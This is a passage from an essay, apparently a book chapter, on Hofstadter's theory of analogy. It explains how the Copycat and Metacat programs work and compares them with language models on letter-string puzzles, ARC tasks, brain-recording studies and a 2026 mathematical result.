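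A better defence is that Hofstadter does commit to a mechanism. He distinguishes his view from associationism, the old idea that one thought leads to another, by saying that a memory has to enter short-term memory and be unpacked there before it can lead anywhere. He also rejects the view that thinking consists only of patterns of activation in long-term memory, citing work by the psychologist Anne Treisman that he takes to show that people build temporary structures as they perceive. This part of the theory can be tested. It would probably be false if people could follow a chain of distant analogies just as well while a demanding task filled their short-term memory.

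The larger claim, that one mechanism handles everything from seeing red to seeing irony, would also need to rule something out, and it could rule out clean separations between these abilities. If one brain injury destroyed people's grasp of proverbs but left them able to name objects, and another did the reverse, a single mechanism would be hard to defend. Ball suggests a related test, checking whether the same neural circuits are at work in each case.

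The findings on memory count against a single mechanism, because different kinds of similarity seem to govern which cases people retrieve and how they match them. Hofstadter and Sander could reply that volunteers working with unfamiliar stories rely on surface features because they lack the deeper categories that experts have. If so, people should retrieve cases by their deeper structure about as readily as they match them by it in fields they know well.

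Hofstadter's claim can also be tested on thinking that seems to follow rules. Someone doing long multiplication seems to use a procedure that works for any numbers. If this too is analogy-making, people should be faster and more accurate on problems that more closely resemble ones they have done before, even when the steps are equally difficult. If practised people did equally well whatever the resemblance, Hofstadter would have to accept that some thinking isn't analogy-making, or explain why the resemblance made no difference.

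## Copycat: how a program makes an analogy

Copycat, the program by Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, differs from the programs Hofstadter criticised because it starts with plain strings of letters and has to build its own descriptions of them. Hofstadter (1984) set out the plan in *The Copycat Project*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology memo. He wanted to know what makes some analogies better than others, and how a computer could come up with the good ones.

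### The letter-string puzzles

In the simplest puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change ijk in the same way. Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995) report that almost everyone answers ijl. Most people describe the original change as replacing the rightmost letter with its successor, the next letter of the alphabet. A solver could instead replace the rightmost letter with d, which gives ijd, or replace every c with d, which leaves ijk unchanged. Few people suggest these answers, and even those who do find them less convincing than ijl.

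In a harder puzzle, aabc changes to aabd, and the solver has to change ijkk in the same way. The usual rule gives ijkl, but this ignores the doubled k. Many people prefer ijll, because they treat the two k's as a unit and change both. In Hofstadter's terms, the concept "letter" has slipped to "group of letters". Some people also want to account for the doubled a. They match aa, at the left end of one string, with kk, at the right end of the other, which leaves c to match i. Since they are reading the second string backwards, they replace i with the letter before it and answer hjkk. The doubled letters give them a reason to read it that way. Reading ijk backwards, with no doubled letters to justify it, would give hjk, an answer Hofstadter and Mitchell call bizarre.

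In the puzzle that asks about xyz, the solver can't replace z with its successor, because it has none. Many people go round to the start of the alphabet and answer xya, but Hofstadter and Mitchell ruled this out so that the solver would have to look at the strings differently. The solver could replace the rightmost letter with d, which gives xyd. The solver could also notice that abc starts at the beginning of the alphabet and xyz stops at the end. If a matches z, then c matches x. The example moves c one step forward, so the solver moves x one step back and gets wyz.

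Many people find wyz deeper than xyd once they see it. Xyd avoids the obstacle by describing the change to abc more narrowly. For wyz, the single idea that one string mirrors the other determines which letter to change and in which direction. The solver also has a reason to adopt that idea, because abc starts the alphabet and xyz ends it. Marshall (1999) shows how much this reason matters in *Metacat*, with a puzzle in which rst changes to rsu. The answer wyz is still possible for xyz, but less convincing because r isn't at the start of the alphabet.

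### The Workspace, the Slipnet and the codelets

Copycat builds its description of a puzzle in a short-term memory that Hofstadter and Mitchell call the Workspace. It starts with the letters, their order, and labels for the leftmost and rightmost letter of each string. The program then adds bonds between neighbouring letters that are the same or next to each other in the alphabet, and groups of letters joined by bonds of one kind. It also adds bridges, which match a letter or group in one string with its counterpart in another, and a rule that describes how the first string changed.

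Every bridge records why its two ends match. In the puzzle with ijkk, a bridge from aa to kk would record that both are groups of identical letters, and that "leftmost" has slipped to "rightmost". The program ignores the fact that a and k are unrelated letters.

The concepts come from a permanent network called the Slipnet, which has about 60 nodes, including the 26 letters, "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". Each node has an activation, which measures how relevant the concept currently seems, and a fixed number called its conceptual depth. Hofstadter and Mitchell gave greater depth to concepts that are harder to perceive directly, so "opposite" is deeper than "successor", and "successor" is deeper than "a". Deep concepts stay active longer and slip less easily.

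The links between nodes have lengths, and a shorter link makes a slippage more likely. Some links carry a label that is itself a concept, such as "opposite", which labels the link between "left" and "right" and the link between "successor" and "predecessor". When "opposite" becomes active, all the links it labels get shorter. One reversal therefore makes others more likely, which is how the program can arrive at several slippages that fit together.

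Small pieces of code called codelets build all the structures. A scout codelet examines a possible structure and estimates its promise. If the estimate is high, the scout posts another codelet to examine the structure further or build it. Some codelets look for anything of interest, while others look for instances of a concept that is already active. No part of the program directs the whole process. Hofstadter and Mitchell took the idea partly from enzymes in a living cell and partly from Hearsay II, an earlier program for understanding speech.

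### Activation, urgency and temperature

A concept's activation changes during a run roughly as follows:

new activation = old activation × (1 − decay rate) + input from the Workspace + input from neighbouring concepts

A concept gains activation from the Workspace when a codelet builds an instance of it there. The concept spreads activation to its neighbours, with more going to close ones than to distant ones. Deeper concepts lose activation more slowly. Suppose that a shallow concept lost half its remaining activation at every step and a deep one lost a tenth. After five steps without new input, the shallow concept would have 3% left and the deep one 59%. A concept whose activation passes a threshold also has some chance of jumping to full activation.

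Codelets wait in a pool, the Coderack, and each has a number called its urgency. Leaving temperature aside, the chance that a particular codelet runs next is:

P(codelet i) = uᵢ / (sum of the urgencies of all waiting codelets)

Hofstadter and Mitchell decided that Copycat should pick codelets at random, weighted by urgency, rather than always run the most urgent one. Suppose that 50 codelets with an urgency of 2 are looking for groups of identical letters, and two codelets with an urgency of 25 are looking for alphabetical groups. With weighted random choice, the search for identical letters gets two thirds of the chances to run. If the most urgent codelet always ran, the search for alphabetical groups would go first, and it could shut out the other search entirely by posting more urgent codelets. Random choice lets the program explore many possibilities at once and give more time to the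 promising ones, which Hofstadter calls a parallel terraced scan.

Temperature runs from 100, when the program has built nothing, down towards 0, when it has many strong structures that fit together. It also determines how random the program's choices are. Suppose a codelet is choosing between two objects, and one has twice the salience (the pull an object exerts on codelets) of the other. At a middling temperature, the codelet is twice as likely to choose the more salient object. At a high temperature, the two chances are almost equal, and at a low one, the more salient object nearly always wins. A simple formula with this behaviour is:

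P(A) = s_Aᵏ / (s_Aᵏ + s_Bᵏ)

Here s_A and s_B are the saliences, and k increases as the temperature falls. The codelet chooses the more salient object 53% of the time when k is 0.2, 67% when k is 1, and 94% when k is 4.

In 1989 Mitchell and Hofstadter defended this scheme in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*. They compared it to playing a slot machine with two arms whose payoffs are unknown. The best strategy is to keep trying both arms while increasingly favouring the one that seems better as evidence builds up. The comparison explains why some randomness is useful, but it doesn't show that Copycat's strategy is the best one, because a gambler learns from real payoffs, whereas Copycat relies on estimates of a codelet's promise that depend on numbers the programmers chose.

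### A run on xyz

Mitchell and Hofstadter illustrate this with a run on the xyz puzzle. The temperature starts at 100. Codelets begin to bond neighbouring letters and to build bridges from abc to abd. They also build a bridge from c to z, because both letters are rightmost, and the temperature falls to 76. The change from c to d has activated "successor", so codelets now tend to read the strings forwards. A codelet's earlier proposal to read z and y backwards fades, and a forward bond starts to replace it. The temperature is now 71.

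Next, the program groups abc as an alphabetical sequence running to the right, and writes the rule "Replace rightmost letter by its successor". It groups xyz the same way and matches a with x, b with y and c with z. The resulting description is orderly, so the temperature drops almost to zero. Since no concept has slipped, the program applies the rule to xyz unchanged and tries to find the successor of z. Z has no successor, so the description can't produce an answer despite the low temperature.

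The failure sends the temperature back to 100, and codelets can now break structures that were almost fixed a moment earlier. They break the bridge from a to x first. The program also strongly activates the node for z, because z caused the failure. Activation spreads from that node to "last letter of the alphabet", and then to "first letter of the alphabet".

After several failed attempts to rebuild, a codelet proposes a bridge from a to z. The bridge requires two slippages, from "leftmost" to "rightmost" and from "first" to "last". Before the failure, the program had treated "first" and "last" as neither relevant nor close enough to support a bridge. On most runs, codelets either never build this bridge or soon destroy it, but here it survives. It influences the rest of the description, so codelets start to read xyz from right to left, as z, y, x. The temperature falls to 60 and then much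 lower.

Finally, the program matches c with x. "Rightmost" has slipped to "leftmost", "right" to "left" and "successor" to "predecessor". When the program applies these slippages to its original rule, it gets "Replace leftmost letter by predecessor of leftmost letter", and changes xyz to wyz.

Temperature has a similar role in simulated annealing, a method for finding good solutions to problems with many possibilities, but there it falls on a fixed schedule. A program on such a schedule would have become less flexible by the time it reached the obstacle. Copycat's temperature depends on the state of its description, so the failure raises it and makes large changes possible again.

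### Copycat's answers and people's answers

Because Copycat makes random choices, it can give different answers to the same puzzle. The table shows how often it gave various answers to puzzles in which abc changes to abd. The results for the first two strings come from Hofstadter and Mitchell's *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making* (1988), and those for xyz come from the 1989 paper.

| String to change | Frequent answers | Rare answers |
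|---|---|---|
| pqrs | pqrt, almost always | pqrd |
| ssrrqqpp | ssrrqqoo, ttrrqqpp | ssrrqqpq, ssrrqqpd |
| xyz | xyd, xyz, yyz | wyz |

The program can read ssrrqqpp from left to right, as it reads abc, but with the alphabet running backwards, and change pp to oo. It can also read the string from right to left and change ss to tt. Both readings are reasonable, and Hofstadter and Mitchell attribute the program's choice between them in one run to bad luck.

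A later version ran 1,000 times on the string mrrjjj. According to Marshall, its most common answer by far was mrrkkk, which was also people's most common answer in Mitchell's surveys. Sometimes it found the less obvious mrrjjjj. To reach that answer, the program has to treat the single m as a group of one, prompted by the groups rr and jjj. The group lengths 1, 2 and 3 then match the steps from a to b to c. The rule's "successor" now applies to length, so the group of three j's becomes a group of four.

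Marshall thinks that Copycat's range of answers resembles people's on many puzzles, and that its final temperature often matches their judgements of quality. The match is encouraging, but the designers built in some of it by giving great depth to concepts they had often noticed in good answers. So it isn't very surprising that the program often settles at a low temperature on answers people find insightful. The variety of its answers is better evidence for the design, because the programmers didn't write a separate procedure for each puzzle.

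Copycat also gives some answers that almost no person would, for example after grouping the last three letters of ppqqrrss as rss. Marshall sees no harm in this, since a program that never tried strange groupings would also miss some creative answers. He worries more that Copycat can't tell when it has done something strange. On xyz, it often rebuilds the description that has just failed. It tries to find the successor of z an average of nine times per run, and sometimes 20 or 30 times, while people usually give up or try something else after a few attempts.

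### Metacat and other successors

Marshall wrote Metacat to deal with this problem. It keeps Copycat's main parts and adds a record of the most important events in each run, as well as themes, which are short summaries of the ideas behind a description. One theme represents matching letters by their position, left with left and right with right. When Metacat reaches the same obstacle several times, codelets can find the themes that the failures share. The program then gives those themes a strongly negative activation, which discourages codelets from building the same description again.

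Metacat can also work backwards from an answer. If a user gives it wyz, it usually starts by matching abc and xyz in the same direction. But the rule for changing abc to abd replaces the rightmost letter with its successor, while the rule for changing xyz to wyz replaces the leftmost letter with its predecessor. Comparing the two rules suggests that the strings run in opposite directions. Metacat then activates the corresponding themes, and codelets rebuild the bridges to fit.

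Metacat stores its answers in a long-term memory and can compare them. For example, it can detect that the answer wyz uses the two ends of the alphabet when abc changes to abd, but that the same answer doesn't when rst changes to rsu. It presents these comparisons in English, in wording that can make the program seem more thoughtful than it is. Marshall's *Metacat Home Page* explains how to switch to a more neutral commentary. His dissertation describes runs in which Metacat produced implausible rules or summarised an answer poorly.

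The same group applied the approach to other small domains. In Robert French's Tabletop, a person touches an object on one side of a table, and the program chooses the corresponding object on the other side, perhaps a spoon if there is no matching fork. Letter Spirit is given a few letters in an artistic style and is meant to design the rest of the alphabet in that style.

### Are letters enough?

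Copycat works within narrow limits. People chose all its concepts, their depths and the links between them. The Slipnet resets at the start of each run, so the program can't use anything from one puzzle to help with the next. It also allows at most one letter to change in the original string, which rules out puzzles such as changing axbxcx to abc, an example given by Predictive Analytics World. Metacat removed many of the restrictions on how strings can change and added a memory for answers, but it still can't create new permanent concepts.

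These limits also make it hard to compare Copycat with its rivals. Mitchell criticised the way ACME makes analogies, but Burns and Holyoak (1994) point out that the two programs were built to solve different problems. Forbus and his colleagues made a broader objection. They think analogy matters most for carrying ideas from one domain to another, as when someone explains heat by comparing it to flowing water. A program that works only with letters can't do this, and its success might depend on peculiarities of the alphabet.

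Hofstadter and Mitchell reply that the puzzles aren't really about letters. They left out the shapes and sounds of letters, the words that letters spell, and arithmetical facts such as how many places separate i from t. This leaves a set of objects with a few relationships. "Successor" stands for any relationship between different things, such as "parent of" or "employed by", and an alphabetical group stands for something like a family or a workplace.

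Marshall adds that the answer mrrjjjj is a small analogy between domains, since it applies the idea of succession in the alphabet to the lengths of groups. He also doubts that the boundary between domains is clear. The comparison between the Second World War and the Gulf War could count as an analogy between two domains or within one, military conflict.

He defends microworlds mainly by comparison with physics. Physicists first worked out how objects move without friction, and only then could they understand motion with friction. In the same way, he argues, researchers should understand how concepts slip in a simple world before they add learning and a large memory. In a small domain, a researcher can also change one letter of a puzzle and see how the change affects people's answers and the program's, which would be much harder with an analogy between two wars.

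This is a good defence of starting small, but the comparison with friction is imperfect. Physicists can add friction to their equations as another force and the laws of motion still hold, but nobody has shown that Copycat's methods would still work with a much larger set of concepts. Hofstadter and Mitchell describe understanding as awakening a few relevant concepts among many dormant ones. Copycat does a very easy version of this task, because it has only about 60 concepts, all chosen for their usefulness in letter puzzles, while someone reading about a war has to find the relevant concepts among everything they know.

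Tabletop is some evidence that the design can work outside the alphabet, but people again supplied the concepts, and the domain was still tiny. A stronger test would be to give the program many more concepts, most of them irrelevant to the puzzle, and see whether it still finds answers like wyz. Another would be to have the program learn the depths and link lengths from one set of puzzles, then test it on a different set.

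## What networks trained by prediction show about both accounts

Unlike Copycat, a large language model starts with no concepts and acquires most of what it knows by predicting text. It is therefore a test of Hawkins's claim that prediction can give a system a model of the world. Language models also solve analogy puzzles that nobody programmed them to solve, so they are relevant to Hofstadter's account too.

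### Learning from the next token

In the main stage of training, a language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then measures how badly the model predicted the token that did come next:

loss = −log p(next token | preceding text)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, which is the same quantity as the surprise in Friston's free energy. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 3.0 if it was 0.05. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and the program moves on to more text. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), had 175 billion parameters and learned from more than 400 billion tokens.

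Next-token prediction is closer to Hawkins's sequence memory, which also learns by predicting what comes next, than to Rao and Ballard's model, which reconstructs a still picture. But a language model ranks all possible continuations by likelihood, while Hawkins and Ahmad's network treats every ending it has learned as equally likely.

Today's language models begin training with nothing like a dictionary. They learn a great deal about the world because that knowledge makes text easier to predict. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls that in 1983 he assumed, as most people in AI did, that programmers would have to build the connection between words and meanings into a machine.

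In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next move in records of the board game Othello. The network received only lists of moves, with no board and no rules. The researchers could still read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. It had learned a model of the board and used it to predict, which is what Hawkins thinks the neocortex does with the world.

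### Capable machines without a cortex

Language models count against another of Hawkins's claims, that engineers must first understand the neocortex and then copy its principles. These models have no built-in cortical columns or reference frames, and they learn from text without moving a sensor. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell says that neuroscience inspired the first neural networks, but that today's networks have diverged considerably from it and the field has moved towards statistics.

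Hawkins could make a weaker claim, that any intelligent system must end up with something like reference frames, whether or not an engineer puts them there. There is some evidence for this. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to Llama 2 language models and found that a linear formula could estimate each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. The models had learned a rough map from text. If that map counts as a reference frame, Hawkins may be right that intelligence needs reference frames, but engineers can produce them without copying the cortex.

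Prediction doesn't account for all of these networks' abilities, however. The version of GPT-3 that Webb and his co-authors tested, which did particularly well on their analogy problems, had also received further training in which people's judgements shaped its responses. Today's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, typically also learn by reinforcement, which rewards good results. The division between learning by prediction and learning by reinforcement resembles the one Ferrier describes between the cortex and the basal ganglia.

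### Hawkins's reply, checked against the systems of 2026

Hawkins doesn't dismiss language models, but he thinks they lack several things that brains have. In an interview reproduced in the forum thread *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*, he calls ChatGPT one of the "more limited forms of AI" and says Numenta has technology that makes such models cheaper to run. The summary of his talk in the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025) lists learning by sensing and moving, structured models, continuous learning, low power and minimal training data among the principles of the neocortex.

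Hawkins's point about continuous learning is still strong. New training can overwrite what a network learned before, as it did in the vision transformer tested against Monty. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is as inevitable in modern language models as in the tiny networks where researchers first saw it more than 35 years ago.

But a language model can also learn without changing its weights, by working from a record of what it has already done. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this happening in a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by acting. The score of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol tripled when it was allowed to keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first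 level under the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol now solved all six levels. Such learning lasts only as long as the record does. Hawkins is right that the weights don't learn continuously, but that no longer prevents a system from learning during a task.

The amount of data is a similar case. GPT-3's training data, at 400 billion tokens, contained thousands of times as many words as a child hears while growing up. Once trained, though, a model may need very little experience to master something new. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution on the levels it completed. People also bring years of experience to a new game. Hawkins's criticism therefore applies to how models acquire their general knowledge, and much less to how they use it in an unfamiliar situation.

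Grounding, the connection between a system's symbols and the physical world, is harder to assess. The games show that a model trained mainly on text can learn by acting and watching what happens, but the actions are moves on a flat grid, which are very different from exploring a mug with a finger. In Riley's (2026) interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Mitchell calls herself agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, but says that having one certainly makes learning more efficient. That fits the evidence so far. Language models seem to have needed a great deal of data to learn without a body, but lacking one hasn't kept them from abstract reasoning.

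### Matching language models to brain recordings

If people also learn language by predicting the next word, activity inside a language model might resemble activity in the brain. Researchers test this by giving the same sentences to people and to a model and recording the activity in both. They fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's activity, then check it on sentences they didn't use to fit it.

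In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models could predict brain activity recorded with scans and electrodes. In some of the recordings, the best models predicted nearly 100% of the variation that wasn't noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain better, but models that were better at other language tasks did not. In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. Activity before a word began carried information about which word was coming. This directly supports Hawkins's idea that the cortex anticipates its input.

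The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski argues in *AI offers theoretical insights into human memory* (2025) that transformers and brains create temporal context, the influence of what came earlier, by a similar process.

A good match between a language model and brain data is weak evidence that the brain predicts words as the model does, because two systems can represent the same features of language but compute them differently. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth found that the representations within a language model that best predicted future words weren't the ones that best matched brain data. Networks trained for other purposes, such as translation, also matched the data well. Antonello and Huth suggest that language models fit brain data because they capture many general features of language, whatever task led them to do so.

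The near-perfect figures also depend on how researchers divide the data. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made close together in time look alike. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings from Schrimpf's study. When they scattered the test items among the items used for fitting, a measure of closeness in time, which contained nothing about language, predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

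The mechanisms also differ. A transformer can directly access any earlier token in its context, while a listener has to rely on memory. The recordings from before each word are therefore better evidence for Hawkins's account than the overall match, because they show anticipation in the brain itself.

### The letter-string dispute, from 2022 to 2024

Hofstadter's letter puzzles became one of the main tests of whether language models can make analogies. Webb and his co-authors gave GPT-3 and 57 students a new set. The puzzles used six kinds of change, such as replacing the last letter with its successor or putting letters in order. Harder versions doubled the letters of the second string, reversed it, or combined several such complications. GPT-3 did better than the students on average, mostly because of its lead on the simplest puzzles. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same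 kinds of puzzle, with a correlation of 0.7 between their accuracies.

Some puzzles required applying a change in letters to words. For example, if abc changes to abd, then "cold, cool, warm" changes to "cold, cool, hot". GPT-3 did well on these too. Webb and his co-authors concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training that was not designed to produce it.

Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar puzzles in its training data. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) tested this by changing the puzzles slightly, using larger steps through the alphabet and an alphabet in an invented order. GPT-3 solved few of the changed puzzles, while people still did well.

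Martha Lewis and Mitchell extended this test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They moved between 2 and 20 letters to new places in the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed solvers the new order. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about as well with a strange alphabet as with the usual one, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. On the hardest puzzles, people and models both did badly, with people at 26% and GPT-4 at 20%.

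They found a similar weakness in puzzles where the solver completes a three-by-three grid of numbers. GPT-4 got 81% right when the missing number was in the bottom right corner, but only 48% when it could be anywhere. People got 72% right on the first version and 77% on the second.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu had already answered Lewis and Mitchell's early results in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (April 2024). They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models of the time were bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used code to find the letters' positions and then did about as well as people. Its mistakes also looked fairly human, since 46% followed a different but valid rule, compared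 with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's early results.

The reply shows that GPT-4 could find the relation once it had the positions. It doesn't fully explain the failures, because Lewis and Mitchell had checked that their models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet. So the models could do each step but didn't combine them reliably. Webb and his co-authors also concede that people don't need to write code to count a list.

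### Letter strings in 2026

Newer models have largely overcome this weakness. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five of them on the shuffled-alphabet puzzles from Webb's reply, with 600 puzzles at each step size.

| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
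| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the 2024 study averaged 51.5% on the puzzles with steps of two letters, and four of the five models scored higher. Correcting a wrong letter in a sequence was especially hard. Qwen3.8-27B managed it only 3% of the time with steps of two letters, while GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every kind of puzzle.

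All the puzzles use one shuffled alphabet, which has been public for some time, so the newer models may have been trained on it. Testing them with a new alphabet would rule this out. These are also the simplest puzzles in the set, which is a bigger limitation for Hofstadter's purposes. The solver applies the same change to different letters and never has to let one concept slip to another, as when "successor" becomes "predecessor" to produce wyz. Each puzzle also has one correct answer, while Hofstadter wanted to know why people find some answers deeper than others. The results show that language models can do more than repeat familiar sequences, but they provide little evidence about slippage.

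### Right answers and the rules behind them

Visual puzzles make it easier to ask which concept a solver used. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler collection that Mitchell's group built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different".

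In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2025 for the rule as well as the answer. With the grids written as numbers, OpenAI's o3 produced the correct grid for up to 77% of the 480 tasks, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. But the rule given was wrong or missed the intended idea for about 27% of o3's correct answers and about 7% of people's.

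In one task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead chose the second smallest of the numbers that occurred least often, which happened to be right. The numbers were arbitrary codes for colours, so this rule would soon fail on other examples. The models' rules mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people's rules did, and objects and shapes less often.

When the models saw pictures, accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule. Using code, o3 described the rule for 40% of the tasks but produced the correct grid for only 29%.

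The comparison with people has two weaknesses. About 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers were too unclear to classify, and people didn't see numbers, so they might have used number tricks too if they had. The study is good evidence that a model can score highly while using a shallow rule, but it can't show how often this happens in models released since.

In *ConceptARC at Scale* (late 2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues looked for shallow rules in another way. They wrote a program that generates new tasks, so they could test each rule on ten grids instead of a few. They used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and all were less capable than the leading systems. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. It had often found a rule that worked for some grids but not others.

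More examples helped a network with only 18 million parameters, trained on nothing but these tasks. It solved all ten grids in 2% of the tasks when it had three examples of each task, and in 58% when it had 24. For that network, at least, much of the difficulty came from having too little evidence about the rule.

### Looking for abstract relations inside the networks

Mondorf and colleagues also tested whether models represent related tasks in similar ways. They recorded a model's internal activity just after it had processed the last example, then measured how often a task's activity was closer to that of a task of the same kind than to that of a task of a different kind. This would happen 50% of the time if the activity were unrelated to the kind of task.

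In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, tasks grouped mainly by grid layout. In later layers, they grouped by what the solver had to do, such as recolour, remove or move an object. The measure of grouping by action peaked at 73.4%, and was still 71.6% when the researchers compared only tasks that looked alike. Tasks with different rules and scenes could therefore produce similar activity because they shared an operation. Grouping by ConceptARC's own concepts was weaker, at 64.5% in the same layer.

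This grouping resembles what Hofstadter means by seeing that two situations are the same kind of thing, but the evidence is only correlational, because Mondorf and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the groupings to find its answers.

Eric Todd and colleagues tested cause and effect by changing the activity of language models. They gave the models pairs of words with opposite meanings and extracted a pattern of activity that represented the relation. When they added this pattern to a model's activity while it read unrelated text, the model produced the opposite of a word in that text. The model therefore represents a relation such as "opposite" separately from any pair of words, much as Copycat's Slipnet has a node for it, but the model learned its representation from text.

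In 2025 Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues traced how a language model completes patterns such as ABA when the items are arbitrary tokens. Some parts of the network replaced each token with an abstract label that depended only on which tokens were the same. Later parts predicted the next label, and the last parts retrieved the token for that label. Through training, the network had acquired a form of the variable binding that Marcus and his co-authors thought might need a special circuit in the prefrontal cortex.

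These experiments are stronger evidence that networks use abstract relations than correct answers alone, because the researchers changed the internal activity and saw the output change. But the experiments cover only simple, well-defined relations, and nobody has yet shown in the same detail how a network finds the gist of a newspaper story.

### From puzzle grids to games

The leading models now solve almost all of the ARC puzzles. In 2025 the winning entry in the ARC Prize competition scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original puzzles. The next winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original puzzles, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Faisal notes that the ARC-AGI-3 score was achieved with a special set-up from OpenAI.

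A model can do well on the grids and still do badly in the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two sets of grids but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In a grid puzzle, someone else has already chosen the examples, whereas a player of the games has to decide what to try and what matters. The games therefore come closer to answering Hofstadter's old complaint that people did the hard part before the program ran.

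One model also changed how it described the problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 translated some games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections on its own. It scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record, though later models have far surpassed it. Copycat reaches wyz by redescribing a string after its first description fails. Opus 5 did something similar in a domain where nobody had supplied the concepts in advance.

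### A new connection in mathematics

Puzzle designers already know the answers to their puzzles, so an open problem is a better test of whether a system can find a connection nobody has seen. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Steven Strogatz said the solution combined two parts of mathematics in a way that people hadn't really tried before. He added that mathematicians would consider this an aesthetic high point if a person had done it.

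Hofstadter and Sander trace Einstein's discoveries to analogies between areas of physics, so by their standards this is strong evidence that a machine can make an important analogy. It also counts against the suspicion that models succeed only by recalling similar puzzles, because the model's training data may have covered both areas of mathematics but could not have included the solution.

Mitchell calls the result creative. It reminded her of EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that combined ideas mechanically and produced hundreds of results, mostly junk, from which a person had to choose. She doesn't know how many wrong paths the OpenAI model followed or how it recognised the right one. Unlike EURISKO, the model delivered a finished solution, so it had to reject any junk itself. Goertzel found that ability missing from Hawkins's explanation of creativity, although the proof doesn't show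 how the model did it.

The model's written reasoning may not reveal it either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research on the steps that reasoning models write before they answer. In one study, replacing the correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones didn't harm performance. In another, 30% to 60% of the steps had very little effect on the answer. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says some of the best-known criticism of reasoning models is based on obsolete ones, and that the unit-distance model reasoned as a person would. OpenAI has published only a rewritten summary of that reasoning.

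Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suspects that the models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. He means this as a more modest description of what they do. But Hofstadter uses "analogy" to mean inexact matching to memory, so for Hofstadter approximate retrieval could describe thinking.

Hodges (2026) argues in *Bongard Problems* that it is hard to say where pattern matching stops and reasoning begins, which complicates the claim that AI systems are mere pattern matchers. In a Bongard problem, the solver looks for a property that all the pictures on one side share and all those on the other side lack. In 1979 Hofstadter placed the skill of solving such problems close to the core of pure intelligence. He also sketched a program that would describe the pictures, compare the descriptions, and let a concept slip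 when it didn't quite fit, all of which is pattern matching.

### Hofstadter's alarm and Mitchell's doubts

Hofstadter long believed machines were nowhere near human thought. In 2022 he and a colleague, David Bender, asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions, such as when Egypt had been transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge. GPT-3 gave the date as October 2016. Hofstadter wrote that such replies revealed a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath the surface.

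A year later he had changed his mind. The forum post *Douglas Hofstadter has changed his mind about A.I* quotes a 2023 podcast in which he called it traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He also compared the progress of AI to an approaching tsunami. He couldn't tell whether it would end humanity, but he thought it might make human beings a small and insignificant phenomenon. He had already told Google engineers in 2014 that he was terrified, but he now expected machines to overtake people sooner.

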